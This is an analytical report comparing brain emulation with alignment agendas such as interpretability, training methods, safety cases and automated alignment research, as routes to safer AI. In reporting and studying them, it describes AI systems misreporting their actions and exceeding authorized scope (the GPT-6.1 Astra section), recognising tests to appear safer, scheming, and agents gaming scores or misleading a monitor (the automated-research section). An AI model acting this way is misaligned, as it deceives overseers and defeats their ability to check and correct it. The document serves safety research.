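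Distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate a larger model, could reduce the cost by much more. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, with 10¹⁶ as a central value. If a distilled emulation needed only that central value, it would run on about 150 H100s and cost $300 an hour, which is not far from a professional's wage. Across the full range of estimates, it would cost between $30 and $3,000 an hour.

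These figures are a weak basis for a forecast. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10¹⁶ as a convenient unit and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, warns that people can get any energy requirement they want by assuming a suitable number of operations per second. He criticizes one estimate that a computer would need 10 terawatts to match a brain. That estimate implies about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is more than most researchers believe necessary.

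Memory requirements could also keep the cost high. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that a brain stores about 10¹⁵ bytes, or one petabyte. Holding that much data would take 12,500 H100s and cost $25,000 an hour, however little arithmetic the distilled model did. Distillation would therefore save a great deal only if the smaller network could work without most of the information in the synapses. That may be possible if the network only needs someone's professional skills, but it is less plausible if it must also keep a lifetime of memories.

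The smaller network would also need examples to learn from. A few seconds of behaviour might be fairly cheap to imitate, since the emulation could produce many short examples. To learn how someone's beliefs change over a year, the network might need examples that each cover a full year of the emulation's life, each costing about $350 million to produce at human speed. If the emulation is conscious, somebody would have to live through those years.

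Even a successful distilled copy would be a simulation and not an emulation, so its users would have to ask, as with any trained AI, whether it will still behave well in situations its training didn't cover.

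## Whether emulation could arrive in time, and whether the research speeds up AI

An emulation can reduce the risks of AI only if it exists before people have to make the most important decisions about AI. Most forecasts put a human emulation decades after AGI. That could change if AI finished the emulation work quickly, or if governments held AI back until emulation caught up.

### When forecasters expect a human emulation

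Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, gives the most explicit forecast. He assumed that an emulation requires affordable computing power, a scanning method, and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a running model. A computer program drew random values for each requirement 100,000 times. In each run, emulation arrived when the last of the three was ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

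Each run used a level of biological detail and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, then extrapolated historical price trends to find when that budget would buy enough hardware. In each run, serious work on scanning began at a random date within 30 years and took about ten more years. The time needed for the neuroscience varied much more widely, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

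Among the runs that produced an emulation, half did so before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and 2.4% before 2040. In another 20% of runs, computers never became good enough. These results depend heavily on the assumed trend in computing prices. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that an earlier version of the model made the cost of computing level off too soon. When Sandberg tried a curve that never levels off, the median moved later, to 2115, because the curve followed the slow long-term trend and missed the faster progress after 2000.

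Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's runs, which now looks too high. Running a moderately detailed emulation would cost about $350 million a year by a rough estimate, which is already within his range of budgets. The date therefore depends more on the neuroscience, and Sandberg was guessing about that. He says progress on such an open-ended problem probably can't be estimated.

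In late 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Most had presented at a conference on computational neuroscience. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose internal causes match the original's so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. The median respondent gave even odds of emulating a worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10% chance of emulating a human by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200.

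These dates are rough because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so "2125" only roughly means early in the next century. Only about 8% of the people invited replied. Many respondents also doubted that a preserved brain contains enough information. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that researchers could build an emulation with the original's long-term memories from a preserved brain and recordings from other members of its species. With recordings from the same animal, the figure rose to 62%.

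Schons is more optimistic, expecting an accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s. He bases this on technological trends and dozens of conversations with experts, and assumes that funders pay for each stage. He adds that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His dates probably differ from the survey's partly because he is forecasting a generic emulation, which is easier than the survey's copy of a particular brain.

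### When forecasters expect AGI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicted when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

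In August the AI Futures Project published a simple version of the calculation. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would arrive when u reached 20. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

This gives a date in spring 2028, or early 2030 if each doubling took ten months. The starting value is also uncertain because it rests partly on surveys of AI company employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

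In November the group moved its forecast to earlier dates, after METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down. The term means roughly that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

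Others doubt that AI will advance this fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters rely too much on tidy test problems. He points to OpenAI's records of its own research, where the length of task that AI could complete reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

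Two other forecasts predate METR's estimate. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032 as of July 2026. Metaculus's definition goes beyond office work to include a long conversation test and a robotics task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), assuming that AGI arrives this century. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

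| Forecast | What has to exist | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | A generic human emulation | Expert conversations and trends | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg | A human emulation | Random draws from assumed ranges | Median 2064, if it ever arrives |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A copy that behaves just like the original person | Survey of neuroscientists | Median 2125 |
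| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers better than the best human team | Modelling and judgement | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus | AI that passes a set of conversation, knowledge and robotics tests | Combined public forecasts | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than most top professionals at non-physical work | Survey of experts and superforecasters | Median 2047 to 2050, if this century |

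Emulation arrives first, or at about the same time, only if Schons's optimistic date for emulation and the Forecasting Research Institute's late date for AI are both right. Even then, the emulation would be generic, and the plan to copy trusted researchers requires emulations of particular people. Emulation could still come first if AI progress stalled for decades, but a safety plan shouldn't rely on that.

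### If AI finished the work

An AI system as capable as the best scientists could trace neurons, write models and plan experiments much faster than people can. Schons doubts that this would greatly speed up the whole programme. The programme has dozens of steps that depend on each other, and many involve handling tissue, where the speed of chemical reactions limits how fast the work can go. People also learn much of this work through years of practice in a laboratory.

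AI should shorten the work far more, according to the source of the running-cost estimate. On that account, a human emulation might be ready about six months after AGI if every step worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, but 12 months or longer is more realistic. The following steps would stay slow.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would stay slow |
|---|---|---|
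| Learning how neurons change with experience | Choosing and analysing experiments | Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | Building the model and finding faults | Each round of scanning and correction takes about two months at best |
| Equipping the laboratory | Designing microscopes and factories | A one-year scan needs about 16,000 microscopes, and the world makes a few hundred suitable ones a year |
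| Scanning the human brain | Tracing and proofreading | Each of 1.2 million blocks of tissue needs four or five days of treatment and imaging |

Much of this has to happen in order. Modellers can't learn much from a test on mice until they have some rules for how neurons change. Nobody should destroy a person's brain until the method works on mice, and a cautious team might also want to test it on monkeys first. More equipment would shorten the final scan, but a three-month scan would need about 64,000 microscopes.

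The estimate of 16,000 microscopes is optimistic because it combines the fine detail of LICONN, the expansion method, with the speed of a microscope 56 times faster. Nobody has yet combined the two at that level of detail. At LICONN's demonstrated speed, a one-year scan would require about 900,000 microscopes.

AI might avoid some of the wait for neurons to mature by simulating the molecules inside them. A simulation can show every molecule at every moment, whereas a laboratory measurement destroys the cell and shows only one moment. But simulating a single plasticity measurement would cost roughly $20,000 to $2 million on graphics chips, compared with $30 to $100 for making the measurement in a laboratory. Nobody has yet adapted today's software to run on graphics chips, and on the ordinary processors it now uses, the simulation would cost 10 to 100 times more. Better algorithms could reduce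 that cost, but even a very clever AI can't do much to make a cell grow faster.

A faster scanning method seems unlikely to remove the need for all this. No current method can show the synapses throughout a living brain, and a new one would have to extract several petabytes of data without damaging the tissue.

Six months also leaves little time to check the emulation. Someone who wanted to trust it for a year would want to see how it changed over a year of experience. That test alone would take nearly two and a half months even at five times human speed, the upper limit in the running-cost estimate.

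Asking AI to finish the work raises a further problem. People can't easily trust an emulation built by an AI they don't trust, because the AI could make a small change to the plasticity rules that no short test would reveal. If they can trust the AI with a task this difficult, they have already solved much of the problem that the emulation was meant to solve. An emulation would then be most useful as a second opinion, provided that people could check the AI's neuroscience more easily than its motives.

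### If AI were paused

Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Some people want a longer halt, during which emulation or human enhancement could catch up. They argue that alignment may be too difficult for today's researchers, even with more time. More capable people would have a better chance and would start with human motives, whether they were emulations or humans whose intelligence had been raised by genetic or other means.

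The argument makes sense if unaligned AI would probably be catastrophic. 80,000 Hours similarly concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the work makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. But it also points out that the world might then face two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to more capable AI. Advocates reply that the second transition would be safer with emulations in charge, because they could think faster than ordinary people. Whether this outweighs the added danger depends on how trustworthy the first emulations are, and they would be under enormous pressure in a situation no human has experienced.

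The halt would also have to last for decades. If governments stopped AI development now, human researchers would need more than 20 years to produce an emulation on Schons's optimistic schedule, and about a century on the survey's median. Enhancement might not be much quicker, because children whose parents had selected them as embryos for intelligence would need about 20 years to grow up.

A pause that began after AGI could be far shorter, perhaps a year or so, if governments let existing AI systems work on emulation while banning more capable ones. Governments would have to stop AI development when systems were good enough to solve the structure-to-function problem but not dangerous enough to take control. Every country and company that could build more capable systems would also have to hold back for at least a year.

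### The value of finishing sooner

Emulation research today could help in such a world by making an emulation ready before the pause collapsed. A simple formula by the same author as the running-cost estimate gives how much this is worth.

Suppose that the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and that the emulation takes T months. The chance that the pause survives until the emulation is ready is e^(−hT). If earlier research saves Δ months, the chance rises to e^(−h(T − Δ)). The gain V is the difference between them:

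V = e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hΔe^(−hT), when hΔ is small

To find the value of h that makes the gain largest, set the derivative with respect to h to zero:

Δe^(−hT)(1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T

The research is therefore most valuable when the pause lasts, on average, exactly as long as the emulation takes to build. Putting h = 1/T into the formula gives

V_max = Δ / (eT), where e ≈ 2.718

The author estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months of a 12-month project. The gain is then at most 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The table shows how the gain changes with the strength of the pause.

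| Average length of the pause | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

Finishing the work a week earlier would make little difference if a pause were very fragile, because it would probably collapse too soon anyway, or very stable, because it would last long enough anyway.

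Since nobody can aim for the ideal pause, the author uses a gain of 0.3%. The next step is to multiply by a 1% chance that the world agrees on a pause and that emulations turn out to be useful. In that world, having emulations before the pause ends is assumed to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Altogether,

0.3% × 1% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points.

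So $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million. On the same assumptions, $10 million would save half as much time, so the first few million dollars would do the most good.

This low result depends mainly on the estimates that $100 million would save 0.3 months and that the chance of a useful pause is 1%. The pause formula matters little, since even the ideal pause would only triple the result. The author assumes that AI would soon redo most of what people had learned before AGI, so even $3 billion spent over 20 years would save only three months. This seems too pessimistic if the money bought something that takes a long time to produce, such as a tested plasticity dataset or a fish emulation that showed which molecules to label. If $100 million saved three months, the value would be about ten times higher. If the chance of a useful pause were also 10%, the value would be ten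 times higher again, or about three in ten thousand. Neither change is absurd, but there is no good evidence for either.

The result would also differ for a pause that began before AGI, when no AI could redo the research. If people needed 22 years to build an emulation and early funding shortened that by two years, the gain could be up to 2 / (2.718 × 22), or about 3.3%. But few people expect a pause to last that long.

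The formula leaves out the time emulations would need to do useful work after they arrived, so the pause would have to last longer than T. It also treats the chance of collapse as constant, which it probably wouldn't be. The chance might fall as governments got used to enforcing the pause, or rise as cheaper chips made the pause easier to break. A convincing mouse emulation might help the pause last by showing governments that waiting had a purpose.

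### Partial emulations and more dangerous AI

Emulation research could also make the problem worse by helping AI companies build more capable systems. 80,000 Hours notes that the data gathered for emulation could lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows ideas from the brain without copying any particular brain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that neuromorphic AI would be less safe than other forms of AI. Its design would be messier than that of an AI engineered from scratch, and so harder to understand and control. It might also lack the compassion and other restraints that a faithful copy of a decent person would have.

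One critic goes further and argues that emulation research does net harm unless it succeeds completely. Before researchers could emulate a person, they would learn how to model single neurons over long periods, how one region of the brain learns, or how a small piece of cortex works. An AI company could use any of these findings to make its systems more capable. It would need only the parts that improve performance, while a safe emulation needs nearly all the parts, including those behind empathy and self-restraint. So for most of its course, the research would add more to AI's abilities than to its safety.

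Machine learning could make this worse. Modellers who can't work out how a neuron learns might train a network to fill the gap, rewarding it when the whole model performs well. Finding a network that performs well is much easier than finding one that works as a human brain does. The resulting model might resemble a person for 30 seconds, then gradually become something else as its artificial learning rules changed it. It would be a capable AI built partly from human components, but the main reason for trusting an emulation wouldn't apply to it.

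The obvious precautions against speeding up AI have drawbacks. A secret project could keep its discoveries from AI companies, but it would have to be very large and last for decades, and its staff could leave at any time. Researchers could decide not to study how neurons learn, but an emulation with fixed synapses might be no more useful than a language model.

This argument is strongest for an emulation programme close to success. It does not show that research at today's level does much harm. Neuroscience has so far given AI companies little they can use. The critic attributes this to how little neuroscientists have worked out. Some investors evidently expect more. A company called Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists has described the aim as finding the brain's "core algorithm". With so much money already funding that search directly, a modest emulation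 project would add less to the danger, although it could still make the crucial discovery.

### Would wiring maps help or hurt?

Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who expects understanding to come before emulation, takes a more favourable view of one part of the programme, mapping the brain's wiring. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) distinguishes the brain's general learning system from the older regions, such as the hypothalamus, that produce its basic drives. He thinks the learning system follows fairly uniform principles, which AI researchers could discover without a complete wiring map. The circuits behind the drives are small, numerous and irregular, so a map should help much more with them. They also matter for safety because they probably give rise to kindness and other social instincts, which developers might want to reproduce in an AI that learns as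 the brain does.

Byrnes's argument works only if the map reveals more about drives than about learning. This is plausible, because a connectome contains little information about how synapses change. But a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and AI companies could study it as easily as safety researchers.

The author of the pause calculation has tried to put a number on the harm from a $100 million investment in emulation:

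days of acceleration per year of AI progress = 365 × (neuroscience's contribution to AI progress) × (the investment's share of relevant neuroscience)

The central estimate is that neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI, because brain research played little part in most of the important advances in machine learning. Artificial neural networks are an exception, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has no obvious origin in neuroscience. The investment would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, so it would speed up AI by about 0.8 days (365 × 0.03 × 0.07). The lower and upper estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

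An acceleration of about a day is believable for a general investment in brain scanning. The calculation is less convincing for research on how neurons learn, because it assumes that each dollar of neuroscience helps AI equally. The critic worries that a single discovery could matter far more than the average. The upper estimate partly allows for this, since it roughly corresponds to a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years. But it still assumes that the $100 million is only a tenth of the relevant spending, and a project aimed directly at the brain's learning rules might account for much more than a tenth of the chance of finding them.

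If AGI arrives before 2030, emulation will probably come too late to help, but the research is also unlikely to speed up AI much. Researchers will barely have finished emulating a fish by then, so AI companies will have little to borrow. The risk of speeding up AI grows if AGI is decades away or governments pause AI development, and emulation also has a real chance of helping in those cases. During a pause, a company forbidden to train larger models might try to get round the ban by looking to the brain for a more efficient design. A government that used a pause to develop emulations would therefore have to control some neuroscience as well as AI.

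Funders who worry that this research might speed up AI could start with wiring maps, benchmarks and studies of the brain's basic drives, which probably carry the least risk. But an emulated researcher would be of little use without accurate plasticity rules, which are what an AI company would most like to have.

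## Machine-learning alignment agendas on the same four factors

Emulation's weak and mixed grades count against it only if the alternatives do better. The main alternative is to work with the AI systems that companies already train, and make them pursue intended goals or at least check whether they do. Some researchers try to read a model's internal states (interpretability), others design training methods meant to produce the intended behaviour, and a newer group hands the alignment research itself to AI systems.

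### Interpretability

A language model's weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. As the model processes text, it also produces long lists of temporary numbers called activations, which are roughly like the firing of neurons in a brain. Interpretability researchers want to know what these numbers represent so that they can tell, for example, whether a model is lying or planning something it hasn't mentioned.

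Interpretability researchers have nearly everything that neuroscientists lack. They can record every activation, change any of them, and rerun the model from the same starting point as often as they like. They also know every weight and the exact rule that turns the weights into an output, but they don't know what the weights are for. Emulation might succeed without that understanding, if Sandberg and Bostrom are right, but interpretability is the attempt to find it.

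Interpretability gets a weak grade for goal clarity, partly because researchers disagree about how much understanding would be enough. Some want to work out a model's whole mechanism, while others would settle for a detector that reliably catches deception. The field also lacks a test that could show that a model has no hidden goals, because researchers who find none may have searched for the wrong thing.

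Its simplest tool is the linear probe. If h is the list of activations at one point in a text, the probe calculates a score

s = w · h + b

by multiplying each activation by a number in the list w, adding the results and then adding a constant b. Researchers choose w and b so that s is high for examples with some feature and low for examples without it. To find out whether the feature affects behaviour, they can change the activations along a direction v that is associated with it:

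h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the size of the change. If the model then behaves differently, the feature probably helps to cause the behaviour.

Both techniques work on current models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which probes detected that a model had recognized a test, and others in which changing the relevant activations altered how safely the model behaved. OpenAI already uses a related method to supervise its own systems. Classifiers check the activations at every token its monitored models produce and refer possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

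Checking every token with a classifier requires a very low rate of false alarms, since even one per million tokens would produce a thousand per billion. More fundamentally, a classifier finds only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought to look for. For scientific maturity, detecting a known feature earns a mixed grade, while showing that a model has no dangerous goals earns a weak one because nobody can yet do it for any large model.

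Researchers can check their methods by planting a hidden behavior in a model and trying to find it, much as Carboncopies tests reconstruction methods on synthetic brains. For example, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is a good milestone, but a planted behavior may be easier to find than one that developed by itself, so the grade for milestones is mixed.

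AI companies fund interpretability research because they use it, and outsiders can study models whose weights are public. But only a few companies can examine the internals of the most capable models, so research on those models depends on the companies' priorities.

### Training a model to behave as intended

Much of today's alignment training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader's scores determine which of the model's tendencies become stronger. The aim is for the model to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. That aim is easy to state, but it is harder to say what would prove that a model meets it.

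OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra shows how far the methods have come. The company planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop early. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope.

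The tests worked as intended and stopped a release. But the engineers had not intended to make the model more deceptive, and the company still had to investigate why it was. Alignment training does not yet offer the foresight that Nelson associates with a mature science. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

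Training gets a mixed grade for scientific maturity if the goal is to make current models behave well in situations that people can check. It gets a weak grade for AI much more capable than its supervisors, because supervisors who can't judge the work can't reliably reward good behaviour.

### Safety cases

One way to make the goal more definite is to require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

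The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's proposed guidelines would require developers to search their training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating, and to keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. Automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training might then teach the model to hide its intentions from anyone reading that reasoning, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

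These rules are sensible, but they don't resolve the central difficulty of getting evidence that a model is safe. A safety case for an aircraft can draw on well-understood physics and long experience with similar aircraft. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Developers can use a safety case to find which claims lack evidence, but they have to get that evidence some other way. The managers with vetoes would also work for the company that wants to train the model. Goal clarity for training is mixed, because developers agree on the aim but not on how to test whether they have met it.

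OpenAI has since proposed a way to decide when developers should have to provide such evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, says that companies would prove their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

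perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower values.

Perplexity is easy to calculate but a poor basis for a shared rule. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity only measures capability, so a developer could use it to decide when to test a model's alignment but not to judge whether the model had passed.

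### Models that recognize tests

Tests are the natural milestones for alignment training, but models are getting better at recognising them. Li's team, from LASR Labs, the University of Pennsylvania and the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three companies' model families tested.

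These scores measure what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they do unprompted. They also depend on which real conversations were chosen. Every judge, whichever company had built it, rated records written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use. This effect accounted for 11% of the variation in scores in one part of the study.

Probes provide evidence that doesn't depend on asking the model. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a finding that internal signs of test recognition appeared in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. The gap might partly reflect other differences between programming tasks and ordinary conversations.

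Recognizing a test matters most when it changes a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, trained models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement might have come from recognizing the tests.

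A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share q of the tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of

10% × (1 − q)

Li and colleagues report that one Claude model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. If q rose by the same amount, the measured rate would fall from 8% to 2%. The model would appear four times safer, although its behaviour in real use would be unchanged.

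Researchers still dispute whether models behave this differently when they recognize a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing signs of test awareness made a model more likely to misbehave in some situations. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. That result is reassuring, but it covers only the awareness that models put into words, and they may recognize more tests than they mention.

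*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model had so often said it was being tested.

Bad results are still informative, because a model that misbehaves in a test it might have recognized is unlikely to be safer elsewhere. OpenAI could therefore act confidently on GPT-6.1 Astra's failures, but it would have learned much less from a good result on the same tests. So training gets a mixed grade for milestones.

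### AI systems as alignment researchers

If alignment research is short of human researchers, AI systems might do more of it. The best evidence so far is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an August study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs (sycophancy), helping with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), and making claims that a source doesn't support.

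For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed a new one and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. After a separate monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using any test data. The agents could see and build on each other's results.

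The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one test and 25% on another would score √(0.64 × 0.25) = 40%. A method that closed none of the gap on one test would score zero however well it did on the others, which discouraged agents from concentrating on the easiest test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

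The agents' leading methods reduced all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up when another AI system questioned the trained models over several turns. But the failures did not disappear, and in two sycophancy runs that the team used for comparison, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150 an hour. Five agents running for 6.4 hours would have used about $130 of computing, not counting the chips for training.

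The comparison favoured the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas while the people could not, and because the team reported the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues present the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison with human researchers.

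A smaller experiment is closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for those who hope each generation of AI can help align the next. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same type of audit, so the result provides little evidence about failures the audit misses.

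The team also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in a few, the agent tried to mislead the monitor about what it was doing. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, though, and a more capable agent with something to hide might be harder to catch.

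The aim of this agenda is clear when a failure already has a good test, but much less clear for alignment research as a whole, which includes deciding what to test and judging work that no benchmark can score. Goal clarity and milestones therefore both get mixed grades. The science is mixed for measurable failures and weak for the harder work, where people might not notice an automated researcher's mistakes. Chen and colleagues warn that progress may also slow, because some failures appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers can't test hundreds of fixes for those in a weekend.

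### People and money

There is no official total for the people or money in technical AI safety, and any estimate depends on what it includes. The same engineers often make a model both more useful and better behaved, so a count could cover only a company's alignment team or the far larger group that includes most of the staff who train its models.

The sources of support are easier to identify. AI companies pay for alignment training because they can't sell a model that ignores its instructions, and they sometimes give up substantial computing power and time for safety. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI has also paused training, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed training new models by six weeks. Governments also contribute through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

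Training therefore gets a strong grade for funding. So does automated research, because companies already pay to develop capable agents for other purposes and each experiment is cheap. However, companies may lose interest in safety work when it delays a product. By contrast, hardly any company has a commercial reason to fund emulation.

### The ratings compared

The table gives the science two ratings because each programme has partly reached its modest goal but not its ambitious one. The modest goals are a fly emulation with fixed synapses, a detector for a known feature of a model, and fixes for measurable failures.

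| Factor | Emulation | Interpretability | Training methods | Automated alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal clarity | Mixed | Weak | Mixed | Mixed |
| Science, for the modest goal | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Science, for the ambitious goal | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Checkable milestones | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Funding base | Mixed | Mixed | Strong | Strong |

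Emulation is not far behind the machine-learning agendas. It has a clearer goal than interpretability, and its ambitious goal is no more obviously out of scientific reach than building an AI that people could trust with great power. Modellers can compare a fly emulation with a fly, but nobody has a perfectly aligned AI to compare others with. This gives emulation a real advantage over training methods, though one too small to change the grade.

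The table also leaves out two large differences. An alignment researcher can test an idea in half an hour, whereas a team testing an emulation method on a new brain must first record, preserve, scan and trace that brain. The modest goals also differ in usefulness, because a training method that makes current models less deceptive helps people immediately, while a fly emulation makes no AI system safer unless much more research follows.

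### Multiplying the chances

To compare programmes as ways of making AI safer, funders need to consider timing and usefulness as well as the four factors:

chance of helping = chance of technical success × chance that success comes in time × chance that it then makes AI safer

Each probability applies only if the earlier conditions have been met. The numbers below are invented to show the effect of multiplying the probabilities together, and the alignment agendas share one set for simplicity.

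Suppose emulation has a 30% chance of technical success, a 2% chance of arriving in time and a 50% chance of then making AI safer. The 2% is close to Sandberg's result that 2.4% of successful runs produced an emulation before 2040. Suppose the alignment agendas have a 20% chance of technical success, a 60% chance of succeeding in time and the same 50% chance of making AI safer.

Emulation: 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.3%

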